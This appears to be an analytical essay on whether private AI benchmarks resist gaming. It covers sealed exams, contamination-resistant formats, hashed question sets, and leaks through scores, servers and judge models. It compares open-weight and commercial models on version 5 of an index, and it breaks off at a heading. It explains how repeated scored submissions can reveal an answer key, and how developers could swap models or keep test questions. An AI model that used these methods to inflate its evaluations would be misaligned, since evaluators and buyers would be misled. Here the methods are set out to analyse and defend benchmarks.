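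Those anonymous accounts are a good safeguard once a model is on sale. They don't help when a developer gives Artificial Analysis early access so that it can publish scores on launch day, as xAI did with Grok 4 in July 2025. The developer then knows who is testing, and a maintainer that wants early access next time has a reason to stay on good terms. This isn't evidence that Artificial Analysis has ever adjusted a score. An outsider with a few thousand dollars could check its scores on the public tests, but readers have to trust the company on the private ones.

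### A sealed exam with later publication

Cruz and Aji propose a compromise modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the organisers keep the problems secret until the contest and publish them afterwards. Before the proposed "LLM Olympiad", the organisers would publish the rules, including time limits, permitted tools and the scoring method. They would keep the tasks and even the task types secret, so that developers could not order practice material in the right format. Each developer would commit to one version of its model before the organisers ran any tasks. The organisers would test every entry with the same software and then release the tasks, the code and the results.

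This would address several kinds of gaming. A developer could not enter 27 variants and publish the luckiest score, though it could still use other tests to choose its best model beforehand. Outsiders could check the answer key after the event. The organisers would normally bar task writers from entering models in the same round, which would remove one conflict of interest.

Commercial models are the weak point. The organisers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, but a commercial model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer could replace it or pass difficult questions to a stronger system. The organisers could ask some questions twice to check whether the answers change, but a developer who cheated carefully would give consistent answers. Cruz and Aji accept that their safeguards cannot detect this, and would list commercial models separately as less well verified.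 Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top five places in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, so the ranking most buyers want to see would be in the less reliable list.

An occasional exam is also poorly suited to the pace of model releases. Cruz and Aji think that even one a year would be valuable. But if it took place each June, GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, would not get a score for nine months. Testers could not use the previous June's exam, because its questions would already be public.

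Having few types of task also makes an exam's scores less precise. Suppose an exam has ten types of task, and a model's ability varies between types with a standard deviation of 15 points. The choice of types alone then gives the model's average score a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points, however many questions there are of each type. The organisers would also need to keep the secret and recruit people to write good tasks for an event with no track record. Cruz and Aji have not yet run a pilot.

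### Questions that models can answer but not learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing a test immediately, but in a form that is useless as training data. When a language model reads a question, it turns the words into lists of numbers and stores some of these numbers in a "cache", which it consults as it writes each word of its answer. The model needs only the cache and one further set of numbers, for the last word of the question, to answer. Ordinary training needs the words themselves, because the model learns by trying to predict each one from those before it.

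A maintainer could therefore publish the numbers in place of the question, along with the answer in plain text. A company that collected the file from the web would have the answers but no readable questions. Each model uses its own internal numbers, so the maintainer would prepare the file for one widely used model, and the numbers would need to be translated mathematically for others. Storage is manageable, because compression could reduce the cache for a text of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from about 50 gigabytes to 350 megabytes for one small model.

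The first difficulty is keeping the text hidden. Researchers have already recovered text from such caches, although the known attacks work less well on many newer models. Anyone who can run the model might also be able to recover the question more easily, by loading the cache and adding an instruction to repeat it. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest adding noise or disguising the numbers to make the question harder to recover, but these changes may also make it harder to answer.

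If the text does stay hidden, people cannot read the questions either, so the test loses the main benefit of being public. FutureHouse could not have objected to the oganesson question if it had been published as a file of numbers. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest checking that models give similar answers to the original and converted versions, but this check would not reveal a wrong answer key.

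Commercial models are also a problem because their developers let customers send text and images but not internal numbers, and the translation requires access to the model's parameters. The developers would have to run the test themselves and report their own scores. A poor translation could also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

The method is also poorly suited to tests in which a model acts and then responds to the results, and most of the current index consists of such tests. It would suit AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and perhaps GDP.pdf, which together make up 30% of the index's weight.

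### Checking a test without seeing it

A third compromise keeps the questions private but lets outsiders confirm that the maintainer has not changed them. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently when only their names change. It published a description of its private questions and a "hash" of each one, which is a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Changing one letter produces a completely different code, and working back from the code to an unknown text is impractical.

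The hashes commit the maintainer to the questions as they stood at publication. If the maintainer later removed a question that a favoured model had failed, or replaced the whole set, the new set would not match the published hashes. Any maintainer of a private test could guard against this kind of dishonesty in the same way, with little effort.

Hashing the questions does not protect against bad ones, because a question with a wrong answer can be hashed like any other. Morla and colleagues acknowledge this and had one professional from each field review the profiles of applicants, borrowers and patients. The reviewers agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels. Morla and colleagues also say that outsiders can confirm the mix of subjects and difficulty levels, but a hash reveals neither, so outsiders have to trust the description until they see the questions.

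The hashes also don't show how a score was produced. For AgentFairBench, Morla and colleagues plan to rerun the private questions on the submitted models they can access, and to label those scores as verified. Every result in the paper is self-reported, including their own.

Hashes would be more useful if the questions were published later. Artificial Analysis could publish hashes of its AA-Omniscience questions now and release the questions when it retires them. Outsiders could then confirm that it had used these questions and count the wrong official answers. The audit would come too late for anyone who had already chosen a model, but a maintainer who knew it was coming would have a reason to check the answers more carefully. The private questions that Artificial Analysis dropped in October for being too easy would be a poor first sample, because most models got them right and their official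 answers are therefore probably correct.

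## How a private test can still become known

Hashes can confirm that a maintainer has not changed its private questions, but they cannot show whether anyone else has read them. Developers can learn about a private test from its scores, from the questions that reach their servers during testing, from the descriptions that maintainers publish, and from people who worked on it. Some of these sources reveal far more than others.

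### What a score gives away

Every score reveals a little about the answer key, and a participant can combine many scores to infer some of the answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and the maintainer will score any set of answers. A participant who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 sets of random answers. By luck, about half score slightly above 500 and the rest slightly below. The participant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 500, so that they score above 500 too. For each question, the participant then picks the answer that most of the 200 sets now give. This final set gets about 64% of the questions right.

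The score of a random set is on average √(1000/2π), or 12.6 questions, away from 500. After the reversals, each set therefore has about 512.6 right answers, so any one of its answers has a 51.26% chance of being right. Of the 200 votes on a question, about 102.5 will be right on average, with a standard deviation of √200/2, or 7.1 votes. The right answer is ahead of a tie by 2.5/7.1 = 0.36 standard deviations, which means that it wins the vote about 64% of the time. For k random submissions on n questions, the general formula is

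score = Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below x.

| Questions | 10 submissions | 50 submissions | 200 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 71% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 57% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 52% | 54% |

On new questions, the participant would be back at 50%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sets instead of reversing them. In the example, this version would reach about 60%. Blum and Hardt simulated it on a contest with 12,000 questions, of which only 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. Rounding the scores doesn't help much either, because the attack still works if the rounding error is smaller than about 1/√n for n questions. On 1,000 questions that is 3.2 percentage points, so publishing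 only whole percentages would not stop it.

Researchers can do something similar without meaning to, through adaptive overfitting. They use earlier results on a test to decide what to try next, and their later work comes to fit chance patterns in that test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common and honest procedure. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label. The analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label in half of the records, kept those that showed the same correlation in the other half, and combined 500 of them into a rule for predicting the label. The rule was more than 63% accurate on the second half, which was supposed to be an independent check. Its true accuracy was 50%, because the labels were random.

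### Limiting what a leaderboard reveals

Dwork and colleagues propose a program that controls the analyst's access to the hidden data. It compares each result on the visible data with the result on the hidden data. If the two are close (within 4 points in the experiment), the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise the analyst gets the hidden result with random noise added. The program stops answering after a set number of disagreements. This prevented the overfitting in the simulation. A maintainer with matched public and private questions could do the same, publishing the public score unless the private one was clearly different. But a tolerance of 4 points would hide most of the gaps between leading models.

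The Ladder is simpler and needs no public questions. The leaderboard stores each participant's best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it keeps showing the old one. With a margin of 3 points, a participant whose best score is 51% still sees 51% whether the next submission scores 49%, 50% or 53%. Random answers to 1,000 questions rarely beat the best score by that much, so the attacker has almost nothing to combine.

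Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error is very likely to be no larger than a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The error is the gap between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the participant's best submission. The guarantee holds no matter how the participant uses earlier scores. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from the attack grows with √(k/n), so 100 times as many submissions make it about ten times as large until it nears its maximum. With the Ladder, the error limit depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, so extra submissions make little difference.

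The guarantee is weak for tests of realistic size. With 1,000 questions and 200 submissions, the exact theorem ensures with 95% confidence only that the error is below about 34 points. Lowering that bound to 5 points would take around 300,000 questions. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, where its error was no larger than the amount the best random submission gained by chance. In the example above, that would be about 4 points instead of 14.

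The Ladder also assumes that each participant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. In 2015 the organisers of the ImageNet image-recognition contest barred the Chinese company Baidu for a year because its researchers had used many accounts to submit at least 200 sets of results, far more than the rules allowed.

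An index could not easily publish its scores this way. A developer's cheaper models would never beat its flagship, so they would never get scores of their own, although many buyers want the cheaper models. The Ladder would be more useful for the private results that a maintainer gives developers before a release.

### Why the old contests overfitted so little

Real contests have shown less adaptive overfitting than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, because there had been little overfitting to prevent.

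Larger studies came to similar conclusions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test to compare with the one researchers had been reusing for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order, and the best ones lost no more than the others. If years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newest and highest-scoring models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little substantial overfitting.

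Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that researchers who react only when a new version is clearly better than the last are applying the Ladder's rule themselves.

These reassuring findings about scores come from a different setting from today's AI benchmarks. ImageNet's standard test had 50,000 images, and the Kaggle contest used 3,600 for its public leaderboard. FrontierCode has 132 tasks and CritPt's hard subset has 40 problems, so each score depends much more on luck, which leaves more noise to overfit. Entrants in those earlier contests also trained mostly on data from the organisers, and Kaggle kept the answers on its own computers. Today's developers train on much of the web, and their servers receive the questions during the test.

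For the current Intelligence Index, repeated scoring is probably a minor threat. The voting attack relies on random answers being right about half the time, but a random answer to a physics problem is almost always wrong. Even if AA-Omniscience consisted of 3,000 yes/no questions, a developer who used 20 scored models to attack it would gain only 2.6 points on the test. That would add 0.26 points to the index, because accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of it. A bigger threat is that developers could submit only their lucky versions.

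The maintainer of a grading server such as CritPt's has to limit how often anyone can use it or how precisely it reports scores. If it returned exact total scores, a developer with two candidate answers to a problem could submit each in turn and keep the one that gave the higher total. Doing this for all 70 problems would take only about 70 extra submissions.

### Questions on a developer's server

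Testing a model exposes more of a private test than publishing the score does. A score with one decimal place can take only about 1,000 values, but testing requires sending the model every question in full. By the time a commercial model appears in the index, servers run by its developer or a cloud company have processed all 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions.

To benefit, the developer has to keep the questions, recognise them and find the answers. Finding the answers is fairly easy for factual questions but takes a lot of work for a long office project. Training on a tenth of the AA-Omniscience questions would add about 5 points of accuracy for a model that otherwise knew half the answers, which would raise its index score by about 0.5 points. Memorising the old public sample would have added about as much. Training on all the questions could add 5 points to the index, more than the gap between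 first and third place when version 5 launched.

Maintainers usually protect a private test with a zero-retention agreement, like the one ARC Prize requires, in which the model's developer promises not to store the questions. Maintainers cannot inspect the developer's servers, so they have to trust the developer, although one that broke the promise would risk its reputation and possibly a lawsuit.

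For some of the strongest models, this promise is not available by default. Anthropic keeps questions and answers for at least 30 days under the policy in *Covered Models*, which applied to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in November 2026. It does so because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. When it introduced the rule in June, it promised not to train new models on the data. ARC Prize nevertheless declined to test Fable 5, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that other evaluators withheld private questions too. Artificial Analysis tested the model before its launch and included it in the index. Both decisions are defensible, though an index that leaves out a leading model is much less useful to buyers.

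Anthropic has since offered some customers a temporary zero-retention option for "their own internal business applications", which may not include a public benchmark. It is also introducing a system that lets customers store the monitoring data in cloud accounts they control. This would suit benchmark maintainers better, if Anthropic lets them use it.

No developer has objected to the anonymous accounts that Artificial Analysis uses to check for special treatment. Co-founder Micah Hill-Smith explained in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that each developer wants to believe its rivals cannot manipulate the results.

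Accounts that hide the customer's identity do little to keep the questions secret. Even without the customer's name, a developer can search its logs for the test's wording, because Artificial Analysis publishes its prompt templates. The instructions for AA-Briefcase always open with the same description of a simulated workplace, so a developer could find every run by searching for that sentence. An anonymous customer also cannot easily negotiate a zero-retention agreement, which makes the two protections hard to combine.

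A maintainer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not need to trust the developer. ARC Prize comes close to this in its prize competition, where entries run on Kaggle without internet access. Entrants must publish their solutions before they receive official scores on the fully private puzzles. These rules exclude GPT and Claude, which run only on outside servers. For its main leaderboard, ARC Prize runs open-weight models through a commercial hosting company if their creators don't offer access, so the semi-private puzzles still leave its control. When it verifies other open-source systems, it audits the code for logging and unknown connections.

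Cutting off the internet protects a private test less when the model runs on remote servers. The offline work computer in AA-Briefcase stops the agent from looking up answers or posting the files online, but everything the agent reads still goes to those servers.

Secure hardware could in principle extend the stronger protection to commercial models. Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory that the computer's owner cannot read, and produce a signed statement of which program is running. The developer would load its model in encrypted form, the maintainer would send encrypted questions, and neither would see the other's material. Both would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and check that the program sends nothing elsewhere. Developers would also have to agree to run their most valuable models this way.

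### The answer key travels too

Grading can leak more than testing, because a judge model needs the official answer or the list of criteria. In Artificial Analysis' current set-up, several judges are commercial models from companies whose models it ranks:

| Private test | Weight | What the tested model's servers receive | What the judge's servers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Tasks and the files the agent reads | Tasks, criteria and finished work, divided among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models |
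| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Tasks and project code | Criteria that need a judge (OpenAI model) |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Questions | Official answers (OpenAI model) |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Tasks | Nothing, since a program checks the result |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Problems that are already public | Nothing, since CritPt has its own grading server |

The first three tests make up 45 of the index's 60 private percentage points. The official answers to AA-Omniscience go to whoever runs the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, which normally means OpenAI or one of its cloud partners. OpenAI may have promised not to keep or use this material, and there is no sign that it has kept or used any of it. But its rivals have to rely on any such promise, and they do not receive the AA-Omniscience answers.

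AA-Briefcase limits the problem somewhat. Artificial Analysis divides the criteria evenly among three judge models and always uses the same judge for a given criterion, so each company's model receives only about a third of them.

AA-Omniscience could avoid the problem almost entirely. Comparing a short answer with the official one is fairly easy, and an open-weight judge on the maintainer's own computers could probably do it well enough. Judging which of two business reports has the better analysis is harder, and the accuracy lost by using a weaker judge might outweigh the added secrecy.

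### What descriptions and samples teach

Developers could practise for a private test even if no question leaked, because the maintainer has to explain what it measures. Artificial Analysis publishes sample tasks, as well as the agent software for AA-Briefcase and the instructions given to the agent. For AutomationBench-AA, it lists the six business areas, names many of the simulated apps, and explains which mistakes reduce a task's score to zero. A developer could have a model write similar tasks, or buy them from a data company such as AfterQuery.

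Detailed results also help developers prepare for a private test. Artificial Analysis breaks down AutomationBench-AA scores by business area and by app. A developer whose model does badly on payroll tasks or in one program knows what to train it on next, without having seen any of the private tasks.

None of this breaks a promise, and some of it improves the model. In Latent Space's interview, Hill-Smith said that "the things that get measured become things that get targeted" and distinguished this from training on the test. Hill-Smith gave the example of competition mathematics, where models have become exceptional but the skill carries over only partly to everyday work. The only remedy Hill-Smith offered was to keep building new tests.

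If practice of this kind added 5 points to every private test, it would add 3 points to the index. That equals the gap between first and third place at version 5's launch, and is six times the gain from training on a tenth of AA-Omniscience. Only part of the increase would be gaming, because some of the practice would help with real office work or programming.

Maintainers could publish less, but readers would then have little idea what a score meant. Cruz and Aji argue that developers can still over-optimise for a type of task when a test is split into public and private halves. Their sealed exam hides even the task types, but only until the exam is over. If a permanent index hid them too, buyers would have to choose a model by its score on an unknown test.

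The answer to a private question can also be public. FrontierCode's tasks are changes to real open-source projects. A model that had learned a solution in training would not need to look it up, so the scanner that catches agents looking up solutions would find nothing. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that material from restricted benchmarks can also spread between models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another.

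### People with access

There is little public evidence of leaks through question writers and contractors. In the best-documented case of a developer with inside access, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath through a contract, not a leak.

A single question writer could reveal only a small part of a private test. If 20 project leads had each written an equal share of FrontierCode's 132 tasks, each would know six or seven. A developer with the solutions to those tasks could raise a score of 46% by about 2.7 points, which is 0.4 points on the index. The people who manage the whole test are a greater risk, because any one of them could pass on all of it.

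Cruz and Aji would therefore divide the work on their exam. A small committee would select and guard the tasks, a second group would run the models, and a third would write the report. They also cite a rule from the international science olympiads that bars people who contribute problems from training contestants.

ARC Prize requires its staff and board members to disclose any shares, advisory roles, or past or pending jobs at companies whose models it tests, and to stay out of decisions about those companies. This should prevent favouritism in testing, but it does not stop an employee who has seen the puzzles from later joining a developer. Replacing the puzzles about once a year limits how long that knowledge is useful.

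## Whether private tests give different results from public ones

Private tests are expensive to replace, and outsiders cannot check them. These drawbacks may be acceptable if private tests give different results, for instance by revealing that a model with good public scores is weaker than it looks. The evidence so far conflicts. A survey of 60 benchmarks found no difference between public and private ones, while some comparisons found wider gaps between open-weight and commercial models on private tests. But the public and private tests in these comparisons also differ in subject and difficulty, so it is hard to tell how much secrecy contributed to the wider gaps.

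### Sixty benchmarks, only four of them private

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 text-only benchmarks. They started with 190 that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba had used in 61 reports, and kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards. They then added others, such as tests in more languages, to fill gaps. For each benchmark, they recorded the scores of the top five models and properties such as its age, its size and whether its test data were public.

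Their saturation index runs from 0 to 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, SE is the standard error of the gap between them, and exp(−R²) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −R². If the top five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an S of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

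Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was weak enough to be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the formula works. Adding questions reduces SE, which raises R and lowers S even if no model's score changes.

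The public and private benchmarks had similar values of S, and Akhtar and colleagues concluded that benchmark creators should not rely on private test sets alone to prevent saturation, which is sound advice. The group's conference slides (EvalEval Coalition, 2026) make a stronger claim, listing private test sets under "Myth Busting" with the verdict "No protective effect once distributional characteristics become known".

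The data cannot support a verdict that strong, because 56 of the benchmarks were public and only four were private. The strongest possible evidence for privacy would have been no saturation in any of those four. But if 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated and privacy made no difference, that result would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. Comparing the values of S instead of counting saturated benchmarks gives a little more information, but the study could easily have missed a large benefit from keeping tests private.

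Saturation is also the wrong measure for judging whether secrecy prevents gaming. Honest progress saturates private tests too, and gaming can make a test look less saturated. Suppose five models would all score 70% on a public test with 900 questions, so that S is 1. One developer then trains on the answers, and its model scores 85%. The gap between first and fifth place grows to 15 points, and S falls to 0.14. On a private version of the test, the scores would have been honest, but S would have stayed at 1 and the test would have looked more saturated.

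### How a square root changes the count

The usual standard error for a gap between two scores divides by the number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n)

They did this to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating the results, since the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. As a result, a test of 900 questions counts as if it had 30.

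If the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth-best 0.89 on a test of that size, using √n gives a standard error of √(0.1715/30) = 0.076, so R is 0.40 and S is about 0.85, which counts as high saturation. The usual formula, which uses n, gives a standard error of √(0.1715/900) = 0.014, so R is 2.17 and S is about 0.01. On that basis, the three-point gap is unlikely to be luck, and the test still separates the models.

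The same happens to real benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues published the figures behind five of their results, which makes it possible to recalculate S with n:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap from first to fifth | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
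| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Three of the five are highly saturated with √n. With n, only LiveBench is, and it barely qualifies.

There is some reason to use a larger standard error, because public leaderboards often combine results from different testers with different settings, which adds error that the usual formula leaves out. But this error has no particular reason to grow with the size of the test, as it does in the √n formula.

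Akhtar and colleagues checked how much the choice of formula matters. When the formula changed, the benchmarks' order from most to least saturated stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category on a five-category scale of saturation. The comparison between public and private tests might therefore hold under a different formula, but the headline figure of 29 out of 60 probably would not.

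### The open-weight gap in version 5

When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The private share of the index also grew, to 60%. The wider gap could mean that open-weight models had been trained for public tests and did worse on private ones, but the timing alone doesn't establish this.

The model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Artificial Analysis counted it as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best models with downloadable weights scored only 32 on version 5, 26 points behind the leader. Kimi had scored 55 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The leader was 3 points ahead then, at about 58. The leading score on version 5 is also 58, so the gap grew because Kimi's score fell by 9 points.

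Secrecy was only one of the things that changed. Version 5 dropped three public tests, added one private and one public test, revised three others and changed the weights. The results on individual tests help to show where the 12 points came from:

| Test | Public or private | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effect on the index gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
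| HLE-Diamond | Public | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | 10% | 67% or less | 67% | None, or in Kimi's favour |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 points or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Private answers | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

Two public tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, contribute about 7 of the 12 points. The average gap, weighted by each test's share of the index, is at most 20 points on the three public tests in the table and at least 17 on the two private ones. These limits don't show which gap is larger, but they also don't support the idea that Kimi did badly mainly because the questions were secret.

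The HLE-Diamond result is especially hard to reconcile with that idea. The exam it refines had been public for more than a year, so Moonshot had plenty of time to train on the older questions, yet Kimi trails Opus 5.5 by the most on this test. Opus 5.5 may also have benefited from memorization, or it may know more obscure facts.

An earlier Kimi model even did unusually well on a private test. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index, which Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) calls comparable to the results of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On AA-Briefcase, which is fully private, it was rated 1543, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1574, while Opus 4.8 was rated 1347. On a chess-style scale, that lead over Opus 4.8 corresponds to winning about 76% of direct comparisons. Kimi K3 came out a few weeks after AA-Briefcase, so Moonshot could have practised on the published sample tasks, but the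 model may simply have been good at office work.

### Measuring the gap in months

Gaps in points are hard to compare between tests, because 10 points may represent a year of progress on one and a month on another. The analysis *how far behind are open models*, published on the forum LessWrong, therefore measures the gap between open and closed models in time. For each benchmark, it sets thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and counts the time from when a closed model (one whose weights the public cannot download) first passed each threshold to when an open model did. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several thresholds in September 2024 that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reached in January 2025, so each counted as a gap of 4.3 months.

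The analysis used about 110 such measurements from 17 benchmarks. It found that open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. The writers suggest that open-model developers may have removed too little benchmark material from their training data, trained for the public tests, or both.

This analysis is better evidence than the saturation study, because it includes more private tests and measures something that gaming would affect. But its public tests, which include mathematics exams and multiple-choice questions, are very different from its private ones, which include abstract puzzles and long programming tasks. All three benchmarks it classes as reasoning tests are private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as a weakness on private tests.

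The way testers collected the scores could also make the private gap look larger, even if the developers of open models gamed nothing. Many scores on the older public benchmarks come from the developers themselves, who can choose favourable settings. On private benchmarks, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and faults in those companies' software can lower a model's score. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems, if it helped at all, would have raised the scores of closed models on a private test. The writers acknowledge the self-reported scores, the hosting faults and OpenAI's access.

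Other estimates of the delay vary just as widely. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier in early December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a delay of six to seven months for cybersecurity. A longer delay on one set of tests than on another may therefore come from the subject or the choice of models rather than from the questions being public.

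### DeepSeek on the US government's tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models on a mixture of public and private tests. It evaluated three DeepSeek models this way on 19 benchmarks, then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine in April 2026. It describes two of the nine, the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and CAISI's own PortBench, as held out and uncontaminated. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

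By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a mistake in its own set-up.

The table shows six of the nine tests. Near the top of the scale, a few points can represent a large difference, so the last column compares odds (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones). On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5's odds are 96/4, or 24, and DeepSeek's are 90/10, or 9, so GPT-5.5's are 2.7 times as high.

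| Test | Held out | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's odds relative to DeepSeek's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 1.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | No | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 2.7 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 4.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | No | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% | 5.2 |
| PortBench | Yes | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 4.5 |
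| ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% | 4.4 |

The two programming tests provide the strongest evidence for keeping tests private. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 7 points below GPT-5.5 on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, and 34 points below it on the private one, PortBench. But faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified limit honest scores to about 84%, which narrows the gaps between strong models. Fixing a reported bug, as in SWE-bench Verified, is also a different task from rewriting a whole program, as in PortBench.

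The other results fit the simpler explanation that DeepSeek does worse on tests that are still hard. It also did badly on the cybersecurity test, even though CAISI built it from challenges on a public platform. On SMT 2025, a mathematics exam, the gap in odds was nearly as wide as on the private tests, though at scores of 99% and 96% a few answers can change that gap considerably.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro on three public tests (SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond and SMT 2025) and on the private PortBench. If DeepSeek had gamed the public tests and OpenAI had not, DeepSeek's model should have lost ground to GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench. It didn't, so either both developers gained similar amounts from training for public tests, or PortBench is better at separating large, strong models from the rest.

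CAISI has a political interest in the comparison. NIST, the US standards agency, presented the earlier evaluation as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which guards against picking tests that make DeepSeek look bad. DeepSeek could choose the benchmarks for its own report, and that choice could explain much of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates of the delay, even if every score was reported honestly.

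### Two models that tie on an index but not at work

Epoch AI has compared its benchmark index with how models perform on its own staff's work, which is further from the usual tests. The tasks include designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and Epoch AI judges the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, it gave 11 tasks to six models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%. The two models also had similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the results from the index and the staff tasks agreed.

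In November the private and public tests gave different results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successors to these models, roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on the work tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task. A customer who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer Fable 5.2 for this kind of work.

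With so few tasks, the size of the difference is uncertain. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The true difference could then be anywhere from about 2 to 32 points.

Even without gaming, the index may also have hidden a real difference, because it combines several subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, two points more than Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Two models can tie overall with quite different strengths, and Epoch AI's tasks may happen to need Fable 5.2's strengths.

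Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks to compare new models with older ones instead of with people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the tests. Only the last is gaming, and keeping the questions secret would not fix the other two. The comparison therefore gives more support to the idea that an index can miss something important to an employer than to the idea that private questions would have caught it.

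### An experiment with matched halves

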